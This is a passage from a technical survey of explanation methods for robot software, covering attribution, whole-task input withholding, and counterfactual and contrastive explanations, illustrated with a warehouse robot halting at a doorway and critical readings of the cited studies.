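Every method in this section must replace the part of the input it removes. On a costmap, free space is a natural replacement because planners deal with it all the time. It works less well if a segment covers only part of an object, since the altered map then contains, for example, half a chair. Camera images are harder. LIME usually fills the removed patch with grey or the patch's average colour, and the network may not have been trained on any such images. *LIMEcraft* (2021) reports experiments by Slack and colleagues in which LIME's altered inputs were distinctly different from the training data. A robot that reacts to a grey patch may be reacting to the unfamiliar image rather than to the object's absence, in which case the score is a poor measure of the object's influence.

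Finding which inputs caused a decision requires an assumption about missing information, and that assumption can change the answer. *A Theoretical Framework for Explaining Reinforcement Learning with Shapley Values* (2025) illustrates this with a driverless vehicle that turns right at a junction after reading a sign with a direction and a distance. One version of the vehicle follows the direction, or chooses at random if it cannot see the direction. Another turns right if it sees either the direction or the distance, and otherwise chooses at random. For both versions, seeing the whole sign raises the probability of turning right from 50% to 100%, and the Shapley formula divides these 50 percentage points between the direction and the distance. The direction gets all 50 in the first version, while each gets 25 in the second. An observer who has only seen the vehicles with a complete sign cannot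 tell which explanation is correct.

Inputs that vary together cause a further difficulty. Suppose a robot has a laser and a depth camera that always measure the same distance to an obstacle, and its planner uses only the laser. An analyst can treat the missing input in two ways:

- **Infer it from the others.** If the laser reading is missing, the camera reveals what it would have been. The two sensors then share the credit equally, although the planner ignores the camera.
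- **Replace it independently.** The laser now correctly gets all the credit. But some of the queries combine a laser reading of 0.4 metres with a camera reading of 3 metres, which never happens in the warehouse. A planner that did use both sensors might treat the conflict as a fault and stop, and the scores would then describe its fault handling.

Lundberg and Lee define their values in the first way but often estimate them in the second, by assuming that the inputs are independent. *The many Shapley values for model explanation* (2019) finds that such choices can change the character of an explanation as well as the size of its scores. *The Inadequacy of Shapley Values for Explainability* (2023) constructs cases in which an irrelevant input gets a nonzero score while a relevant one gets zero, even when the values are computed exactly.

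### How the division into parts changes the result

SLIC groups nearby points that look alike, regardless of which object they belong to. As *LIMEcraft* points out, a single segment can therefore contain several objects. If a pallet touches the door frame on the costmap, the two may share one segment and one score, even though a worker can move only the pallet.

The way a document image is divided into segments can strongly affect LIME's explanations. Telnoff, Boros and colleagues (2026), in *When Superpixels Fail on Documents*, used LIME to explain a network that sorts scanned pages into types such as invoices and forms. They ran LIME repeatedly on the same page and scored how closely the runs agreed in ranking the segments, with 1 meaning identical rankings. Quickshift, a common way of segmenting images for LIME, scored 0.43, SLIC 0.79, boxes drawn around the text 0.93, and a plain grid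 of 16 squares 0.98. The text boxes also helped reveal that the network was using identification codes printed on the pages as a shortcut, which the standard segments often hid.

*Effect of Superpixel Aggregation on Explanations in LIME* (Schallner, Rabold and colleagues, 2019) compared the segment LIME ranked highest in images of malaria-infected cells with the area a person had marked. The average overlap, where 1 is a perfect match, was 0.52 with Quickshift's default settings and 0.98 with the best of the other segmentation methods. The choice of segments therefore matters, but a close match with a person's marking does not prove that the network used that area.

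A warehouse firm can avoid much of this trouble by dividing the costmap into objects its staff recognise, such as pallets, racks and door frames. For camera images, someone has to choose segments that suit the task.

### Explaining what a camera detects

A robot that works beside people may use an object detector, a network that draws boxes around the things it recognises in an image and gives each box a label and a confidence. LIME can explain why a detector finds a battery somewhere in a picture, but an engineer may want to know why it drew one particular box. Andres, Martinez-Seras and colleagues (2024), in *On the Black-box Explainability of Object Detection Models*, tested methods for this purpose on the detector YOLOv8 in two industrial settings:

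- a workspace that a person shares with a robot arm, with 96 images from three cameras, 18 of which they used to test the explanations;
- an area where a robot arm assembles battery kits, with only seven images, all of which they used to test the explanations.

An existing method called D-RISE covers the image with thousands of random masks, each of which hides part of the scene. After each mask, it looks for the new box that best matches the original and multiplies the overlap between the two boxes by the detector's confidence. The score of a pixel at position $(x,y)$ is then

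$$S(x,y)=\frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N}s_i\,M_i(x,y)$$

where $N$ is the number of masks, $s_i$ is the result for mask $i$, and $M_i(x,y)$ is 1 if the mask leaves the pixel visible and 0 if it hides it. A pixel scores highly if the detector usually finds the object when that pixel is visible. Andres and colleagues' own method, D-MFPP, calculates the scores in the same way, but its masks follow the outlines of segments in the image at several scales, while D-RISE uses a random grid.

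They also proposed a measure of explanation quality called D-Deletion. A program removes the highest-scoring pixels first and records how the detector's confidence falls. The measure is the area under the resulting curve, so a low value means that the explanation found pixels the detector depended on. Earlier versions accepted any object with the right label, so in a picture of many batteries, confidence in "battery" stays high after one is removed, even if the explanation was right. D-Deletion counts only boxes that sufficiently overlap the original one. For individual batteries, D-RISE scored 0.62 on the older measure and 0.03 on D-Deletion.

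The table compares the two methods on D-Deletion.

| Number of masks | Workspace, D-RISE | Workspace, D-MFPP | Batteries, D-RISE | Batteries, D-MFPP |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 500 | 0.070 | 0.051 | 0.078 | 0.071 |
| 1,000 | 0.052 | 0.068 | 0.070 | 0.063 |
| 5,000 | 0.044 | 0.047 | 0.043 | 0.043 |
| 10,000 | 0.039 | 0.047 | 0.034 | 0.041 |

Andres and colleagues recommend D-MFPP when there is time for only a few masks. The results support this at 500 masks, but in the workspace D-MFPP did worse with 1,000 masks than with 500, and worse than D-RISE. With so few images, differences of this size may be due to chance. In a separate comparison on the battery images, D-RISE with 5,000 masks scored 0.034 instead of 0.043. That difference is larger than any between the two methods at 5,000 masks or more.

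The size of the hidden area also matters. LIME, with about 100 segments per image, explained detections of people better than D-RISE (0.063 against 0.082) but did much worse for the small robot gripper (0.032 against 0.006). A method that slid a small square across the image failed to explain detections of people at all. D-RISE has the opposite problem of hiding too much. With this study's settings, each grid cell had a 25% chance of staying visible, so the detector was typically tested on images with three quarters of the workspace hidden, unlike anything a working camera would record.

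In an example from the workspace, D-RISE highlighted the person's head. Such a result can prompt a safety engineer to test whether the detector still finds workers whose heads are behind a shelf. The explanation alone does not show that the detector would miss them.

### Predicting when a grasp will fail

Inputs that are already separate numbers don't need to be divided into segments. *Comparative Analysis of Post Hoc Explainable Methods for Robotic Grasp Failure Prediction* (Alvanpour, Acun and colleagues, 2025) uses a simulated robot hand with three fingers, each with three joints. The 18 inputs are the torque and speed of every joint. The dataset has nearly a million grasp records, 55% of them failures. The team trained a decision tree and a random forest, which combines 300 such trees, to predict failure.

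They compared LIME with two methods that read the inside of the trees, Tree-SHAP and TreeInterpreter. For the forest, the average times per explanation were:

| Method | Needs the model's internals | Time |
|---|---|---|
| TreeInterpreter | Yes | 0.002 s |
| Tree-SHAP | Yes | 0.076 s |
| LIME | No | 4.666 s |

A firm without access to the predictor's internals would therefore wait about 60 times as long for an explanation as with Tree-SHAP. That wait of nearly five seconds is too long to stop a bad grasp, but it may be acceptable when explaining the grasp afterwards.

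In the example that Alvanpour and colleagues examine most closely, all three methods identified the torque in the first joints of fingers 1 and 3 as important, but they ranked the two differently. For the failures that the forest predicted in the test data, Tree-SHAP and TreeInterpreter typically ranked its top three inputs in the same order. LIME's rankings agreed only weakly with theirs and sometimes ran in the opposite direction. Tree-SHAP and TreeInterpreter might be expected to agree because both follow the structure of the trees, so this doesn't prove that LIME was wrong. But LIME has a weakness here because it can change one torque without changing the others. Three fingers squeezing one object probably produce related torques, so such a change can describe a grip that the hand could never have.

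These scores explain the forest's predictions, and the forest is separate from the software that moves the hand. The forest missed 17,806 of the 54,370 failures in the test data, or about a third. In those cases, even a perfect attribution only explains why the forest predicted that the grasp would succeed. To find out why the object fell, an engineer would have to change the torques in the simulator and repeat the grasp.

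## Finding which inputs mattered over a whole task

A robot produces hundreds of outputs on a trip through a doorway, and a LIME or Shapley score usually explains only one of them. In closed loop, an input can have a large effect on one movement and none on the outcome of the trip, or the reverse.

Suppose an engineer has corrected the warehouse robot's outline, and the robot now approaches a 90-centimetre gap with 10 centimetres of space on each side. When it is 4 metres away, the engineer hides a rack from the planner, and the robot's heading changes by 3 degrees. The rack gets a low score because the change is small, but if nothing later corrects the heading, the robot arrives 21 centimetres off centre and gets stuck. Closer to the gap, the engineer hides a box for one reading, and the robot swerves by 20 degrees. The box gets a high score, even though the robot steers back once the box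 reappears and passes through.

*Explaining Reinforcement Learning with Shapley Values* (2023) makes the same distinction mathematically. Shapley values for a policy describe how much each input contributes to the robot's decisions, but not to its performance. For example, if the best action is the same in every situation, no input should get credit for performance, since the robot would do equally well without any of them. *A Theoretical Framework for Explaining Reinforcement Learning with Shapley Values* therefore explains behaviour, outcomes and predictions of outcomes separately.

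### A policy that looks robust at single moments

Malili (2026), in *Imitation Policies Learn a Proprioceptive Anchor*, measured how far the two kinds of sensitivity can differ. The study used simulated robot arms trained on human demonstrations with noisy readings of an object's position. Malili shifted the reading at single moments and compared each policy's response with that of a policy trained on clean readings. On a task with a can, one type of network trained on the noisiest readings responded only 9% as strongly, so it appeared well protected against sensor errors.

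Malili then ran the policies with a constant error of 10 millimetres in the reading. All 15 policies that passed the study's checks followed the error more than their single-moment responses suggested, and eight followed it almost fully. This is probably because people steer towards the object, so the arm's position in the demonstrations is a clue to where the object is. When the policy drives the arm, its position only reflects the policy's earlier mistakes. With perfect readings, the networks that had looked best protected succeeded in only 22% of their runs, compared with 100% for those that had learned from clean data.

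Single-moment scores can still be useful if someone first checks them against whole runs. Malili plotted success against single-moment sensitivity for some of the can policies, then used the curve to predict the success of new policies. The predicted success rates were 76% and 40%, and the actual rates were 76% and 38%. But the amount of noise in the training data predicted success equally well, so the experiment does not show that low sensitivity caused the failures.

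### The Interventional Significance Score

Zhang, Xu and colleagues (2026), in *Embodied Interpretability*, score camera images throughout a recorded run. They tested their Interventional Significance Score (ISS) on π0.5, a vision-language-action model that controlled a simulated arm using three cameras. The algorithm has five steps:

1. Take the images from one moment of the recording, query the policy and note its action.
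2. Lay a coarse grid over the images, pick cells at random and replace them with a blurred version.
3. Query the policy again and square the difference between the new action and the original one.
4. Add this number to the total of every region that the mask hid, and repeat with new masks.
5. Divide each total by the expected number of times the region was hidden, then move on to a later moment. Scores for the moments in between come from interpolation.

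For region $i$ at time $t$, the score is

$$S_t(i)=\frac{1}{N(1-p)}\sum_{k=1}^{N}(1-m_{k,i})\,\lVert a_{t,k}-a_t\rVert^2$$

Here $N$ is the number of masks, $p$ is the probability that a region stays sharp, and $m_{k,i}$ is 1 if mask $k$ leaves region $i$ sharp and 0 if it blurs the region. The original action is $a_t$, and $a_{t,k}$ is the action under mask $k$. Zhang and colleagues used 100 masks and set $p$ to 0.3, so a typical mask blurred about 70% of the image.

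Only the order of the scores is meaningful. For example, suppose hiding a pallet changes the squared action by 1, while hiding the wall changes nothing. The pallet scores 1, but it is also hidden in 70% of the masks that hide the wall, so the wall scores 0.7 on average even though it has no effect on the action.

ISS covers a whole run but does not explain the outcome in closed loop. Each query uses images from the recording, so the altered actions never move the robot. Zhang and colleagues chose this design to separate the effect of one decision from the effects of earlier ones. In the doorway example, ISS would give the rack a low score at 4 metres and would never reach the moment when the robot got stuck.

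### The Nuisance Mass Ratio and generalisation

The Nuisance Mass Ratio (NMR) condenses these scores into one number. Someone first divides each image into the robot itself, the objects and surfaces that the task requires, and "nuisance" regions such as walls, shadows and unrelated objects. The ratio is then

$$\text{NMR@}k=\frac{\text{number of regions in } H_k \text{ that are nuisance}}{\text{number of regions in } H_k}$$

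averaged over the images. $H_k$ contains the highest-scoring regions, which together hold $k$% of the total score. If 50 of the 200 regions in $H_k$ lie on the wall beside the door, the ratio is 0.25. A high value suggests that the policy has learned to steer by something that could change without warning, such as a poster.

Zhang and colleagues argue that NMR predicts how well a policy generalises. They fine-tuned π0.5 on 3,600 runs of 18 tasks, then tested it on those tasks and 23 new ones, with 25 trials per task for each of five random seeds. The policy succeeded in 59% of trials on the trained tasks, 29% on 13 new tasks that resembled them, and 17% on ten tasks with no similar objects or movements. Across all tasks and seeds, NMR@10 had a correlation of −0.77 with the success rate, so it accounted for about 59% of the variation in success.

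That is a strong relationship, but it is weaker evidence about generalisation than it seems. The correlation combines trained and new tasks, so part of it could reflect the difference between the two groups. Success also depends on how difficult the task is. The policy never put a ring on a peg, a task it had trained on, yet it pulled a USB stick out of a computer in 98% of trials without having trained on that task. The 205 data points represent only 41 tasks, and $k = 10$ was the best of five values. A more convincing test would be to calculate NMR first and then use it to predict success among the new tasks alone.

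The experiment also compared tasks under a single policy. A firm choosing between two robots needs to know whether the one with the lower NMR will cope better with a new warehouse, and finding that out would require comparing many policies.

### What these scores require

The masking, querying and comparing steps in ISS need only the network's inputs and outputs. The theory behind the score describes replacing parts of the network's internal representation with average values, but the algorithm blurs the images instead.

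The squared difference works well only if the policy favours one course of action. If a robot can pass a pallet equally well on the left or the right, a small blur may make it switch sides and produce a very large score. Like LIME, the procedure also requires a policy that is deterministic or uses fixed random numbers, as in Malili's study.

NMR also needs a label for every region. A simulator provides exact labels, but in a real warehouse people or another network would have to provide them, and their errors would carry over into the ratio. Someone also has to decide what counts as a nuisance for each task. A forklift's shadow is irrelevant to picking up a cup but could help a vehicle detect something coming round the corner.

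ISS is too slow to score decisions as they are made, so it can only be used for analysis afterwards. Scoring one moment with 100 masks took 5.18 seconds, while the policy made a new decision every 0.4 seconds. A 30-second task has 75 such decisions, so scoring all of them would take about six and a half minutes.

### Withholding inputs phase by phase

Kim and Park (2026), in *IMPACT-VLA*, let the altered actions move the robot. Their method, also called IMPACT-VLA, starts from one successful run and works as follows:

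1. Cut the run into phases at the points where the robot's movements change.
2. Pair every phase with every type of input. Each pair, such as "wrist camera during phase 2", is a block.
3. Put the robot back at the start and run the task again with some blocks withheld. During a withheld block, the policy receives an average image, an average reading or an empty instruction.
4. Record whether the robot completes the task.
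5. Repeat with other combinations, and calculate each block's Shapley value, treating the blocks as players and success as the payoff.

The policy receives new observations throughout each rerun, so errors can build up or the robot can correct them.

To find the phases, Kim and Park calculate a statistic for each possible cutting point:

$$C=\sqrt{\frac{n_1n_2}{n_1+n_2}}\;\lvert\bar a_1-\bar a_2\rvert$$

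Here $n_1$ and $n_2$ are the numbers of time steps before and after the cut, and $\bar a_1$ and $\bar a_2$ are the average movements, measured in standard deviations. If a robot drives straight for 50 steps and then turns for 50, the averages differ by 2 and $C$ is 10. That is above Kim and Park's threshold of 5, so a new phase begins at the turn. The policy they tested produces eight actions per query, so the program moves each cut to the nearest query.

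The method requires a simulator that can restart from the same position, control over what the policy receives, and a clear test of success. It doesn't require access to the network's weights. Because it also needs a successful run, it cannot start from the halt at the doorway, but an engineer could apply it to a successful trip through the same door to find out what that success depended on.

### What the reruns found

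Kim and Park applied the method to OpenVLA-OFT, a vision-language-action model, on 30 simulated tasks for a robot arm. The inputs were an external camera, a wrist camera, readings of the arm's position, and the instruction. In 25 of the 30 tasks, the most important input changed at least once between phases of the task. In one group of tasks, the instruction mattered most at the beginning, and the wrist camera and position readings became more important later.

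A single score per input would hide this pattern, but the figure of 25 comes from a lenient count. Most tasks had four to six phases, which gave three to five chances for a change. Inputs could also tie for first place, and in 60% of the changes at least one leading input stayed the same. The rankings were fairly stable whether Kim and Park replaced the withheld inputs with grey images, blur or noise, with correlations of 0.73–0.82 between the rankings from different replacements.

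They then compared several ways of ranking the blocks. One test withheld the top one to five blocks and measured how much success dropped. The other kept only those blocks and measured how much success remained. A higher number in either column means a better ranking.

| Ranking method | Top blocks withheld | Only top blocks kept |
|---|---|---|
| IMPACT-VLA | 0.810 | 0.104 |
| Withholding one block at a time, with reruns | 0.780 | 0.017 |
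| Change in the immediate action | 0.670 | 0.030 |
| Random order | 0.278 | 0.005 |

The single-moment ranking, based on the immediate action, was much better than chance but clearly worse than IMPACT-VLA. This supports rerunning the task, although the comparison favours IMPACT-VLA because its ranking comes from the same kind of rerun that the tests use. Withholding one block at a time did almost as well as IMPACT-VLA in the first test, so an engineer who only wants to know which inputs the robot can't do without may not need Shapley values.

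### Recovery after losing an input

Reruns can also show whether later inputs make up for an earlier loss. Kim and Park distinguish behavioural recovery, in which the arm returns towards its original path, from functional recovery, in which a later input allows the task to succeed whatever path the arm takes.

They examined pairs of blocks that seemed redundant, meaning that the later block mattered more when the earlier one was missing. Functional recovery occurred in 81% of these pairs, and in 63% it occurred without behavioural recovery. Behavioural recovery was most common, at 50%, among control pairs with almost no interaction. A return to the old path is therefore poor evidence that a later input kept the task from failing. If the warehouse robot loses its camera early and swings wide, it may still get through the door using its laser. An explainer that compares only paths would overstate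 the camera's importance.

Kim and Park also report that the later blocks' contribution to success rose from 0.025 to 0.082 when the earlier block was missing, a factor of 3.3. Much of this increase follows from their selection of pairs, because they included only those in which the later block had gained importance. A new set of reruns provides more persuasive evidence, since 38 redundant pairs still showed the effect on average.

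Success can be a misleading measure. *DeRail* (2026) describes runs in which a policy given altered camera images completed its task by accidentally bumping into things. Other policies failed when their instruction was changed to "remain still", but many of them carried out a recognisable but different task. An engineer should watch a sample of the reruns before trusting a table of successes and failures.

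### Why this belongs in simulation

For $N$ blocks and $L$ random orderings, the method needs $L(N+1)$ runs, because each ordering starts with every block withheld and restores them one at a time. Suppose the trip through the door has four phases (approaching, lining up, passing through and driving on) and the robot has four types of input. That makes 16 blocks. With the 128 orderings that Kim and Park used, the engineer needs

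$$128\times(16+1)=2{,}176$$

runs. At 20 seconds each, they take about 12 hours. Trying every combination once would take 65,536 runs, or 15 days.

The 12 hours of runs give only moderately precise estimates. Suppose restoring a block turns failure into success in 15% of the orderings and success into failure in 5%. Its estimated Shapley value is 0.10, with a standard error of about 0.04, so the engineer could not confidently rank it above a block with a value of 0.07. Halving the error would require four times as many runs, which would take two days.

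One simulator can finish the runs overnight, and 12 copies can finish them in about an hour. In a real warehouse, someone would have to return the robot to its starting point 2,176 times and let it drive towards people and racks with its sensors partly disabled. The method is suitable for simulation before deployment or after a major software update, but not for an operator dealing with a halted robot.

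A firm can use the results to plan its real tests. If the camera matters only while the robot lines up with the door, staff can check that stretch of floor in low sun and at night. A quicker first pass would withhold one block at a time. With 20 runs for each of the 16 blocks and 20 with nothing withheld, this would take 340 runs, or just under two hours.

### What access to the network adds

*What do VLM-Based Vision-Language Navigation Models Rely on* (Makowski, Gode et al., 2026) compares ISS with methods that use the network's internals. It studies four models that steer a robot through buildings by following instructions such as "go down the hall". One of the internal methods, Integrated Gradients, changes the input gradually from a corrupted version to the original and uses the network's gradients to add up how much each part affects the output.

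The researchers marked the important image areas at 200 decision points and checked how much of each explanation's top-scoring 1% fell inside those areas. In a separate test, they blurred the images in the robot's memory while it drove.

| Model | ISS inside marked areas | Integrated Gradients inside marked areas | Success, memory intact | Success, 90% of memory blurred |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CorrectNav | 66% | 52% | 56% | 36% |
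| AwareVLN | 60% | 46% | 58% | 16% |
| DualVLN | 55% | 42% | 49% | 22% |
| NaVILA | 48% | 47% | 50% | 14% |

Access to the network did not produce better pictures of what mattered, at least by this measure. ISS's advantage disappeared when the researchers counted the top 50% of each image instead of the top 1%. Agreement with people's markings is also an imperfect test, as it was with the malaria images.

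The memory test is further evidence against relying on single moments. Blurring CorrectNav's memory changed its individual decisions substantially, yet its success fell the least of any model. AwareVLN's decisions were less sensitive to the blurring, but its success fell the most. Makowski and colleagues found no apparent correlation between sensitivity and success, though four models are too few to rule one out.

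Internal access is more useful for locating a dependence within the network. In *VLA-Trace*, Shi, Ren and colleagues (2026) blocked particular connections inside π0.5 and reran its tasks. With no connections blocked, its success rate on one set of tasks was 96%. The rate fell to 11.5% when they stopped the network from combining the images with the instruction before it generated actions, but was 96.5% when they hid the instruction only during action generation. Another model, OpenVLA, failed completely when the instruction was hidden during action generation. Removing the instruction from the input could show that it mattered, but not at which stage.

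Engineers with access to a model's internals can also try to repair it without retraining. Makowski and colleagues noticed that AwareVLN reasoned in words less often with an unfamiliar fisheye camera. They added a fixed set of numbers to one layer of the network, which made it reason first. In just over 40 trials on a real robot, success rose from 37.2% to 74.4%. However, they applied the change only after an operator had seen the robot fail, so the higher figure combines the runs that succeeded without the change and the 59% of failures from which the robot then recovered. They did not test how often the robot would recover if given a second chance without the change, so it is unclear how much of the improvement came from the repair.

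## Answering "what if" and "why not"

When a robot stops at a doorway, a high attribution score for the gap shows that the gap mattered, but not how wide it would have to be for the robot to drive through. A counterfactual explanation gives that width. A contrastive explanation explains why the robot stopped instead of doing what the operator expected, such as going through another door.

### The smallest change that alters the outcome

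Finding a counterfactual is a search problem. Let $x$ be the inputs when the robot decided, $f$ its software and $T$ the set of outputs the operator is asking about, such as any path through the door. The search looks for

$$x^{*}=\arg\min_{x'\in A}\;\sum_i c_i\,|x'_i-x_i|\quad\text{subject to}\quad f(x')\in T$$

Here $A$ is the set of inputs that count as possible, and $c_i$ is the price of changing input $i$ by one unit.

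In the doorway example, the planner accepts a gap $g$ only if $g\ge b+2m$. The gap was 90 centimetres, the entered width $b$ was 84 and the margin $m$ was 5, so the gap was 4 centimetres too narrow. The robot would have driven through if the gap had been 4 centimetres wider or the entered width 4 centimetres smaller. Reducing the margin by only 2 centimetres would also have been enough, because it counts on both sides. If a centimetre of change has the same weight in all three values, the search therefore returns the smallest change, a margin of 3 centimetres.

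This answer is true but poor advice, since the margin keeps the robot from scraping the door frame. If the engineer raises the margin's change penalty to 3, the answer's total penalty becomes 6, and the other two answers tie at 4. The explainer should then report both tied answers, because a worker would need to act on one at the pallet and an engineer would need to act on the other in the settings.

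The answer also depends on how the search measures distance. If it minimises the sum of squared changes with equal weights, it widens the gap by 0.67 centimetres, reduces the entered width by 0.67 and reduces the margin by 1.33, which few operators would know how to use.

### Real-time answers from linear model trees

A neural network with many inputs has no simple rule to solve by hand. Gjærum, Strümke and colleagues (2022), in *Real-Time Counterfactual Explanations For Robotic Systems With Multiple Continuous Outputs*, search a linear model tree instead, the kind of surrogate that has a linear formula in each leaf. Their program works as follows:

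1. Find the leaf that contains the robot's current state.
2. Order the leaves by how many branchings separate them from that leaf.
3. Within each leaf in turn, find the state that best balances a small change in the inputs against a large change in the action.
4. Give that state to the real network and record the action it chooses.

The third step needs a balance because "a different output" has no obvious meaning when outputs are continuous. A thruster at 10.1 kilonewtons already differs from one at 10. The program therefore minimises

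$$z=|x-x'|-(y-y')^2+s(x')$$

where $y$ and $y'$ are the original and new actions and $s(x')$ counts how many inputs changed, since people prefer short answers. The printed formula subtracts $s$, which would reward changing more inputs, so the sign here follows the written description. If the user asks about a particular action, the program should look for a result close to that action instead.

Gjærum and colleagues tested the method on two simulated systems, averaging the time over 250 states:

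| System | Inputs | Outputs | Leaves in the tree | Time per answer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pendulum that a motor must keep upright | 3 | 1 | 220 | 0.21 s |
| Vessel docking in a harbour | 8 | 5 | 312 | 0.036 s |

Both are fast enough to use while the robot is working. Because the fourth step queries the network, the answer always gives the action the network would choose in that state. The study assumes that the tree imitates the network well enough to find good states and does not measure how often a smaller change would have worked.

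The ordering of the leaves could also delay or exclude the best answer. Suppose a tree for the warehouse robot first splits on whether the gap is at least 94 centimetres. Gaps of 93 and 95 centimetres then lie on opposite sides of that split, so the program reaches one from the other only after searching the entire half of the tree where it started. If the program orders only the closest leaves, as Gjærum and colleagues suggest to save time, it could miss the best answer altogether.

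### Answers that physics or the plant rules out

The pendulum shows how a search can produce an impossible answer. Two of its inputs are the horizontal and vertical position of the rod's free end. Suppose the rod is 1 metre long and its end is 0.6 metres to the right of the pivot and 0.8 metres above it. A short answer would change only the horizontal position. But the rod's length is fixed, so at that height its end can only be 0.6 metres to the right or left of the pivot.

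Gjærum and colleagues propose two remedies. The first is to replace inputs that depend on each other with independent ones. When they rebuilt the pendulum's tree using the rod's angle, the tree always gave possible answers. The second is to add the equation of the circle to the search as a constraint. Both are harder for the docking vessel, whose inputs depend on one another in more complicated ways that engineers may not fully know. Constraints can also make the search harder.

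The warehouse robot has the same problem if its inputs include the width of the gap and the distances to the obstacles on either side. An answer that widens the gap to 94 centimetres but leaves both distances unchanged describes a doorway that cannot exist. A network's output for such a state may mean little, as with grey patches in camera images.

Other answers are physically possible but useless. If the door frame is 100 centimetres wide, nobody can make a gap of 110 by moving a pallet. Gjærum and colleagues argue that the usual demand for answers people can act on, familiar from rejected loan applications, does not apply to robots, because it makes no sense to change the robot's state. That may be right for a vessel in the middle of a manoeuvre, but warehouse staff can move pallets and correct settings. The set $A$ should therefore contain only changes that the person asking can make:

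| Person asking | Can change | Smallest change that lets the robot through |
|---|---|---|
| Warehouse worker | The pallet's position | Widen the gap by 4 cm |
| Installer | The entered width | Enter 80 cm or less |
| Safety engineer | The margin | Reduce it to 3 cm on each side |

The installer's answer exposes the fault, because the robot is actually 70 centimetres wide. The worker's answer gets it moving today, but the robot will probably halt at the next narrow gap.

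### When the surrogate is wrong about the robot

A firm that has only logs cannot carry out the fourth step, so its "what if" answers describe the surrogate. They can be wrong about the real robot even when the surrogate's fidelity is high. A search for the smallest change stops at the surrogate's boundary between halting and driving, because going further would make the change larger. If that boundary is as likely to be slightly too low as slightly too high, about half the answers will fail on the real robot. If the errors follow a bell curve with a standard deviation of 2 centimetres, adding a 4-centimetre buffer to the change raises the success rate to about 98%.

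A surrogate can also rely on the wrong variable. Love, Andriella and Alenyà (2025) warn in *Temporal Counterfactual Explanations of Behaviour Tree Decisions* that counterfactuals from surrogate trees may cite something that only correlates with the true cause. If pallets stand in the doorway mainly at the change of shift, a tree might learn to split on the time of day. The resulting explanation would be that the robot would have gone through an hour later, which is false if the pallet is still there.

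Even a correct answer from the real software covers only one moment, so the robot may start through a 94-centimetre gap and stop again halfway. Checking this with a rerun can be easy at a doorway, since a worker can move the pallet by the stated distance and watch.

### Why this path and not that one

An operator who asks why the robot took path A and not path B has already supplied the alternative, so the explainer only has to find out what was wrong with B. Brandão, Canal and colleagues built two planners that can do this in *Towards providing explanations for robot motion planning*. The user draws B by marking a few points along it. The first planner checks whether B breaks any constraint, such as avoiding collisions, and if so looks for a permitted path C close to B. It then compares how well A and C meet the planner's objective. If A does better, that explains the robot's choice. If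 C does better, the planner missed it and would have needed a different first guess to find it.

They tried four questions on a simulated Toyota robot with an arm:

| Question | Answer | What the explainer had to control |
|---|---|---|
| Why not approach the handle from the front? | The user's path hit an object, and the nearest permitted path cost more | Costs and constraints |
| Why did the robot fail to reach the tap? | It would succeed without the speed limit and with the target 15 cm away from its original position | Constraints |
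| Why did the arm fail to move from above the table to below it? | The planner started from a bad first guess | The first guess |
| Why not go round the left of the table? | The planner stopped after 10 seconds and would have found that path in 30 | The time limit and the stopping rule |

The last column involves much more than inputs and outputs. Brandão and colleagues used standard planning programs without needing to read their code, but they had to know what the planner was minimising and be able to change its settings. Their method for explaining failures also solves the problem again for every combination of constraints, which means eight combinations for three constraints and 1,024 for ten.

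In a survey, 29 roboticists with a median of four years' experience in motion planning gave all four explanations a median satisfaction rating of 6 out of 7. Three of them wanted the answer about the time limit to explain why the other path took longer to find. The respondents were neutral about how well ordinary planners explain failure. They were experts rating prepared examples, so the survey does not show that a warehouse operator would understand the answers.

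Nav2's pricing rule shows why costs matter. Suppose the robot takes a 20-metre route through the doorway, 4 metres of which cross cells at half the maximum cost. The operator expected a clear route of 26 metres through another door. With weight $w$, the doorway route costs

$$16+4\left(1+\frac{w}{2}\right)=20+2w$$

If $w$ is 2, this comes to 24, so the robot chooses the doorway. If $w$ were above 3, it would have taken the other door. An installer can act on that answer, but only someone who knows the scoring rule can calculate it.

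Someone who can only query the planner can learn part of the answer by drawing a virtual obstacle across the doorway on the costmap. If the planner then chooses the other door, that route was possible but the planner had ranked it lower, assuming it reliably finds the lowest-cost path. *Why Did My Robot Choose This Path?* (2024) addresses the same question for off-road vehicles. It combines a shortest-path search with inverse optimisation, which works backwards from a path to the costs that would make it the best choice.

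### Causes from simulated alternatives

A robot may give way to a forklift because of where the forklift was about to go, and altering a single map cannot explain that. *Causal Explanations for Sequential Decision-Making in Multi-Agent Systems* (Gyevnar, Wang and colleagues, 2023) presents CEMA, a method for finding such causes. CEMA starts from a moment before the action and simulates 100 ways events could have continued. It then checks what tended to happen in the simulations that included the action.

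Suppose the warehouse robot stops in 60 of 100 simulations. A forklift crosses its path in 54 of those 60 but in only 4 of the other 40, so the crossing is a strong candidate for the cause. CEMA uses logistic regression, a standard way of predicting a yes-or-no outcome, to weigh many such features at once.

It finds the robot's purpose separately, by comparing results with and without the action:

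$$\Delta_j=\mathbb{E}[r_j\mid\text{action}]-\mathbb{E}[r_j\mid\text{no action}]$$

Here $r_j$ is one part of the reward the software tries to increase, such as avoiding collisions or arriving sooner, and $\mathbb{E}$ is an average over simulations. The part with the largest difference becomes the stated purpose.

In one of four simulated driving scenarios, another car cuts in front of the driverless car and slows down, and the driverless car changes lanes. CEMA's explanation was that changing lanes would shorten the trip because the other car was slower. The causes it identified matched experts' explanations in all four scenarios, and it still found the main causes when the researchers increased the traffic in the first scenario to 20 vehicles. In a survey of 200 people, its explanations scored about as well as the best ones written by other members of the public.

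The method ranks causes by correlation, so it cannot reliably separate events that always occur together. If every forklift that crosses also sounds its horn, the simulations cannot show whether the crossing or the horn made the robot stop.

Gyevnar and colleagues say CEMA needs only a model that can simulate the system forward. But in their tests, that model came from the driving software they were explaining, which also supplied the predictions of other cars' movements and the parts of the reward. A warehouse firm would need a simulator that runs the supplier's software, along with a model of how forklifts and people move. The firm could measure delays and collisions itself, but without the supplier's help it would not know whether the planner takes them into account.

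### Asking a behaviour tree

Love and colleagues use behaviour trees, such as the one in Nav2, to answer contrastive questions, or questions about why one thing happened and not another. Their program turns the tree into a causal model, a diagram of which events and variables affect which others, and records what happens as the tree runs. To answer a user's question, the program changes one earlier variable at a time and recalculates everything that depends on it. If no single change produces the event the user expected, it tries pairs of changes.

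An operator might ask why the robot backed up at the doorway instead of driving on. The first answer could be that the local planner reported failure. The operator can then ask why it failed and trace the causes back through earlier runs of the tree.

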